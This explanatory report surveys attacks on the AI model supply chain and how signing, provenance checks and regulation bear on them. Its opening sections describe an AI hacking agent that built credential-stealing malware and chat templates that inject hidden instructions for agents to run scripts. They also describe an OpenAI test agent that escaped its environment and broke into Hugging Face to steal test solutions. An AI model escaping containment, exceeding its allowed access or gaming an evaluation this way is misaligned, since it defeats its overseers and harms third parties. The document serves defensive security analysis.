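On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what it called a tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The security company JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an automated hacking agent built on a language model, had created and uploaded the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

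Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malicious program published the agent's access key and database password on Hugging Face. This allowed JFrog to identify the agent, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It contained no weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for settings that seemed to belong to a particular system for running models, so the agent may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

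Both models sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that blocked every other outside site would still have been exposed. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Models altered after users had downloaded them

The five malicious models that Düzgün found among 3.27 million repositories came from two accounts. All five were GGUF files advertised as "uncensored", meaning someone had removed the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The attacks used the chat template, a small program inside the file that arranges the conversation into the text given to the model. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

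The account Mir2k published two GGUF models with Windows spyware hidden after the weights. Software for running GGUF files never reads that part, so the models worked normally. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German follow-up, Mir2k uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the spyware. A user still had to copy and run the command.

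The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at AI agents that can run commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to do so. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the downloads by 27 November:

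| Models | Downloads | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's first model | 1,488 | The user ran a command printed by the model |
| Mir2k's second model | 458 | The same |
| timdedid's three models | 482 | An agent obeyed the hidden instruction |
| Total | 2,428 | |

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the instruction that would start it. Nobody knows how many computers the files from either account infected.

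Düzgün found the models with a tool built to read the templates and look for extra data at the end of each file. A check of the templates alone, run one day before the scan, would have found nothing wrong with the Mir2k models. Antivirus software did not flag the files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, which excludes many language models.

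By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But the same malicious file was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the files matched by comparing hashes, without downloading the model.

Security researchers demonstrated malicious chat templates in 2025, more than a year before these attacks. Düzgün knew of no earlier public report of attackers combining such a template with a hidden program and switching it on days later.

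### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder who controlled Hugging Face could alter models that users already trusted, without persuading anyone to try a new one. In July 2026 an intruder got into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the attack began with a malicious dataset. The company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in that process let this one run code on a server. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring software detected the intrusion by connecting several warning signs.

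An AI agent escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI was measuring how well the agent could find and exploit software flaws. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, spread over four and a half days. After OpenAI acknowledged that the agent came from one of its internal tests, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July 2026. Schneier (2026) quotes the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

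On 16 July the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked that its published software packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the agent had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had reported that the agent had read five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

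No hosted artefact is therefore known to have changed. But the agent reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code, and Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. A company that recorded the hashes of its models before 9 July, when the recovered activity begins, can compare them with those of the current files. Others have to rely mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation.

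The agent seems to have been looking for test solutions, so the incident shows little about what a saboteur could have done with the same access.

### Which protections would have stopped them

In the attacks through public models, the attacker owned the account that uploaded the files and could have given them valid signatures. For each case, the table shows what a signature would have contributed and which other measure would have helped most.

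| Case | Checking the sender's signature | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's infected projects | Detects an infection added after signing, but not an earlier one | Reading the controller's code with a separate, clean computer |
| ACAD/Medre.A | Detects the worm only if the recipient rejects files missing from the signed list | Running AutoCAD scripts only from approved folders |
| Imitation Qwen2 models | Passes | Leaving trust_remote_code off |
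| ARTEX agent's models | Passes | Leaving trust_remote_code off and using PyTorch's restricted loader |
| Mir2k models | Passes before and after the change | Replacing the template with a reviewed one |
| timdedid models | Passes | The same, or making agents ask before running commands |
| Dataset used against Hugging Face | Passes | Isolating the servers that process datasets |

A user who accepted only models signed by a short list of known developers would have rejected all the malicious models, but this rule would also exclude most quantized and fine-tuned copies. A company that needs such a copy could make one itself from the developer's signed weights.

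Fixing the version would have only partly helped with Mir2k. A user who recorded the file's hash on 24 November and refused any other version would not have received the instruction to start the hidden program. But that version already contained the program, and the file would have matched the recorded hash.

A user who rebuilt the model from its declared inputs and compared the whole file would have found the hidden program. Comparing only the tensors, as in Liu and Tsai's experiment, would have missed both Mir2k's program and its template. The safetensors format would have blocked the hidden program, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but a model in that format can still come with a malicious chat template in a separate file.

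The intrusion at Hugging Face is the one case where authors' signatures could have protected users of trusted models. If the agent had altered a signed model, users who checked the signature would have noticed, as long as the author's key was not stored on Hugging Face.

### Downloads, victims and attack rates

The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. One person may download a model several times, and automated systems may download it without anyone using it. Mir2k's program would not have harmed a user who didn't run the command.

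Attackers can also inflate a model's download count to make it look popular. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and was among the most popular on Hugging Face in May, with more than 200,000 downloads. Claw Times reports that 667 accounts had liked it and that HiddenLayer thought most of those accounts were automatically generated. The download count may have been artificial too.

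Download counts can also be too low. A company may download a model once, store it on an internal server and distribute it to hundreds of engineers. Hugging Face's figure would not include those copies, or the 173 downloads from Ollama.

Case reports show which routes attackers have used, but not the rate of attacks. Calculating a rate would require the number of attacks and the number of files shared, and neither is known for private exchanges. Stuxnet was discovered because a computer kept restarting, the first fake Qwen2 models because of forgotten backup files, and the ARTEX agent because it stole from itself. The reported attacks are therefore not a random sample, and more careful attackers are probably under-represented.

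Some reports also describe files that may not have been intended to harm anyone. heise online's *Hugging Face* covers two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's security checks had not marked as unsafe. The one the researchers examined looked like a demonstration of a new technique. Counting it as an attack would make attacks seem more common, but leaving it out requires guessing what its creator intended.

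### Why quiet poisoning would rarely be reported

None of the reported model attacks is known to have used poisoned training data to make a model give wrong answers. The attackers wanted passwords, money or control of a computer, and their programs had to do something visible to get them, such as using electricity to mine cryptocurrency or sending stolen data over a network.

A poisoned surrogate model for a bracket would predict too low a stress for certain shapes. An engineer who noticed would probably suspect the mesh, the training set or a wrong unit before the supplier. If a bracket broke, as the drone propeller did in the laboratory experiment, investigators might blame the material. They would need the original training data and a correct solution to trace the fault to the dataset, and even then an attack might look like an honest mistake.

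The lack of reports is therefore much weaker evidence for poisoning than for malware. If each attack has a chance p of becoming public, the chance that k independent attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − p)^k.

If 50 attacks had taken place and half of all attacks became public, the chance of hearing about none would be practically zero. If only one in 100 became public, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one, but they show why an empty record could be consistent with dozens of poisoned datasets or with none.

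Poisoning may still be rare. An attacker who wants money can earn it sooner with a cryptocurrency-mining program, whereas sabotaging a bracket requires knowledge of a particular product and a reason to want it to fail. Stuxnet's builders had both, and they also hid the altered code from engineers who might have looked for it.

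## What engineers say they check and what official guidance asks

Software companies commonly sign the products they release but seldom verify signatures on what they receive. Manufacturers' habits are harder to judge because few surveys have covered the files they exchange. Most developers report keeping fewer records and doing fewer checks than official guidance sets out, though not all of that guidance is binding.

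### Signing and verifying software

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. All 18 said their organisations sign final products. Only three said they verify signatures on components from outside, mainly for commercial software. Two people, both from one organisation, verify the signature on a finished build before deploying it. One engineer whose colleagues sign their code changes said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

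The interviewees' reasons for not verifying were that few open-source components carry signatures and that a stranger's signature gives little reason to trust the code. Many companies instead scan components, rebuild them from source or keep their own copies. These precautions are useful, but a scan does not show whether a file came from the expected supplier.

The interviews probably make the industry look more careful than it is. The researchers recruited many participants through a conference committee and professional contacts, and most worked on security products or in security teams.

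Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, studied nine companies already working on supply-chain security. They interviewed 61 practitioners in 2022 and 2023, then scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted). The table shows some of the averages.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Use automated security scanners | 0.97 |
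| Give customers a bill of materials | 0.19 |
| Give customers provenance records | 0.08 |
| Require signed code changes | 0.08 |
| Use bills of materials from suppliers | 0.03 |
| Rebuild software and compare the results | 0.03 |

A company with one team piloting a task scored 0.25. If one of the nine companies had a pilot and the rest had done nothing, the average would be 0.25/9, or about 0.03. Rebuilding and using suppliers' bills of materials had therefore barely begun. Companies saw the value of rebuilding but did not want to commit the time and resources. The score for producing signed statements about software is 0.07 in one table and 0.17 in another, both low.

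These interviews took place before most companies had started thinking about models and datasets in the same way. At an industry meeting in September 2025, participants discussed extending SLSA to track how developers build AI models, including by recording where training data came from and keeping hashes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) lists this among the meeting's new ideas, so it was probably not yet common practice.

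### Tracing where a model came from

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports interviews with people who reuse trained models about how they choose a model and what makes them trust it. It treats provenance as one of the things they may need to know. In a larger survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues asked how people establish provenance. The respondents were 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub, about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users.

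Many published models are modified versions of an earlier model, called the base model. The survey asked respondents how they verify which base model they are working with, and let them choose several methods.

| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tags and description on the hosting site | 60% | 40% |
| Consult academic papers | 56% | 35% |
| Rely on the organisation's reputation | 48% | 24% |
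| Audit the model or inspect its weights | 24% | 15% |

The most common method, relying on a model's tags and description, offers little protection against an impostor, who can write anything in them. Only 28% of publishers and 31% of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Respondents said the information was scattered across several sites, or that nobody had documented the base model. Of the publishers, 22% said they fully document more than 80% of their models, and most blamed a lack of time.

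Provenance was also a low priority. When asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% of users chose performance below the publisher's claims, 19% chose security flaws in the weights or code, and 9.5% chose the origin of the data. This may help explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no code that verified a flagged model before loading it.

### Trust in formats labelled safe

Users may see less need to check a model if the software offers a "safe" way to load it. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined five machine-learning libraries and five model-sharing sites, then tested two loading methods that their developers present as secure. These were the safe mode in Keras and the Skops format for models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Both describe a model in JSON, a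 text format for structured data, so the loader does not need pickle.

The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a model file run an attacker's code. A Keras file lists the model's layers by name, and the loader accepted almost any Python function in place of a layer. A malicious file could name the function that starts other programs. Keras's developers responded by allowing only functions from trusted modules, but one of Keras's own functions could turn safe mode off. With an older type of Keras file, the loader silently ignored the safe-mode setting. In two of the Skops flaws, the loader checked one part of the file's description but acted on another.

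The developers have fixed all six flaws, but a text file that tells software which functions to call can still be as dangerous as a program. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that users should not rely on safe mode for this level of protection.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their test attacks to Hugging Face. The site labelled two of the three Skops attacks "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

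The researchers surveyed 62 people to see how such labels affect trust, without telling them the subject was security. The results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants looked at four short programs and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10.

| Loading method | Average comfort | Worried that the file could run malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 83% |
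| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 15% |
| PyTorch, restricted loader off | 5.9 | 53% |
| PyTorch, restricted loader on | 7.0 | 25% |

PyTorch's restricted loader and Keras's "safe mode" both block simple attacks, so it is reasonable to feel somewhat more comfortable when they are on. But a setting's name also seems to affect how safe people feel. Without the restricted loader, PyTorch can run any code in a pickle file, yet only about half the participants worried about this. Far more worried about the Keras program with "safe mode" switched off. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is small, and people who feel comfortable may still take precautions.

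### Problems that developers report

Developers' public discussions show which problems they notice. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Their software classified 312,868 as related to security, and they read a sample of 753.

They defined security broadly enough to include accidental crashes, and 35% of the posts concerned software or files that did not work together. Weaknesses in outside software packages came up in 24%. Only 3.7% concerned data integrity. Examples included a training dataset that contained links to malicious sites and a user's fear that an untrusted computer might alter the data.

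Developers in the sample proposed only six remedies for problems with data, all meant to keep data private, and none would have detected an altered record. As with incident reports, the small number of posts about data integrity is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. The study also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out problems that companies discuss privately.

### What manufacturers say

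The closest survey of manufacturers dates from 2020. *State of Security Awareness in the AM Industry* (Yampolskiy, Bates and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 69 people from 64 organisations with an interest in industrial 3D printing, or additive manufacturing. Of the 56 who answered a question about their biggest security concerns, 50 chose theft of technical data and 23 chose sabotage. Only 20 of 53 said their organisation had assessed the risks to its 3D printing.

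Twenty-one of 51 respondents had a security programme that covered printing, and 19 of those programmes were part of the organisation's general computer security. General computer security may protect the design files but is less likely to detect altered firmware in a printer. Some respondents said that companies send design files by email. One worried that a file could be changed after it left the company, but the survey did not cover whether recipients check for such changes.

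Five of 55 respondents said their organisation had experienced a cyber incident related to 3D printing. None of the five described the incident, and ransomware on an office computer could also have qualified. The answers therefore do not establish Yampolskiy and colleagues' conclusion that real attacks specific to 3D printing have already happened.

AIA's paper on engineering software reflects the experience of large aerospace companies, though it is not a survey. It recommends tools that can show who made a product and trace later changes. According to the paper, technologies such as blockchain are complex and expensive to adapt, so companies normally use them only in larger programmes.

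No published survey seems to have asked manufacturers or systems engineers how often they verify the hash or signature of a design file, simulation or dataset. Software developers' answers are only a rough guide to what they do. Software teams can automate verification when they install a package, while a machine shop that receives a design by email may have no signature to verify. But manufacturers usually know their suppliers and inspect finished parts, which can reveal some faults even if nobody checked the file. The software interviews do suggest that a manufacturer should not assume its customers verify files just because it signs them.

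### The 2025 guidance on AI data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on protecting data used in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises the guidance's three main concerns as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (gradual change in the data a model receives).

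CISA's *AI Data Security* covers AI systems from development to operation. It recommends that organisations record where their data came from, use hashes to check that nobody has altered it, and sign approved revisions.

The guidance is not binding. NSA (2025) describes it as best practices and recommendations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure to review it. That audience includes many organisations that share engineering models.

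### Binding rules in US defence and the EU

The US Defense Department's 2023 instruction on digital engineering binds the department's own officials and affects contractors through their contracts. A programme can have a digital thread without anyone verifying the hashes or signatures of a contractor's files.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. These duties apply to providers, the organisations that develop such systems or sell them under their own name.

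The Act's documentation rules also require providers to describe the provenance of training data where relevant, and how they obtained and selected it. Providers must keep records and guard against poisoning, but the Act does not prescribe hashes, signatures or re-derivation. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses, such as safety systems for critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

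Many engineering models will fall outside these duties even then. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. A surrogate that helps designers choose a bracket's shape is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it is not a safety component of the finished product. A model that controls a water plant's safety systems is more likely to be high-risk.

| Text | Binding? | Recording provenance | Verifying files or data |
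|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 guidance on AI data | No | Recommended | Recommended, with hashes and signatures |
| 2023 US defence instruction | Yes, for the department's officials | Supported by digital threads | Not guaranteed by a digital thread |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems, once the duties begin | Required where relevant | Measures against poisoning required where appropriate, but method left open |

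### How practice compares with the requirements

The guidance goes furthest beyond current practice in asking recipients to verify what they receive. Only three of the 18 people Kalu and colleagues interviewed did so for outside components. The EU's documentation duty would also require more than many model publishers now provide, although most of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey may never sell a high-risk system.

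Evidence on compliance is limited. The EU duties have not begun, and there seem to be no published figures on how many organisations follow the 2025 guidance. The nearest measure of compliance with the US defence instruction is GAO's low count of digital threads, but many of the programmes GAO examined are exempt.

Earlier US rules on software may show what to expect. A 2021 executive order led the government to require its software suppliers to attest that they used secure development practices. Williams and Migues found little adoption of attestations, provenance records or bills of materials, even though these were becoming mandatory. Some interviewees seemed to regard them as a formality that nobody strictly enforced. The companies they studied were somewhat more likely to supply a bill of materials than to use one, so a rule that only requires suppliers to send records may produce records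 that customers never read.

Kalu and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that standards and regulations had no direct effect on their use of signing, though some had adopted bills of materials in response. Refusing unsigned files may do more to encourage signing. One interviewee's company signed its programs largely because the platforms that ran them would have blocked unsigned ones.
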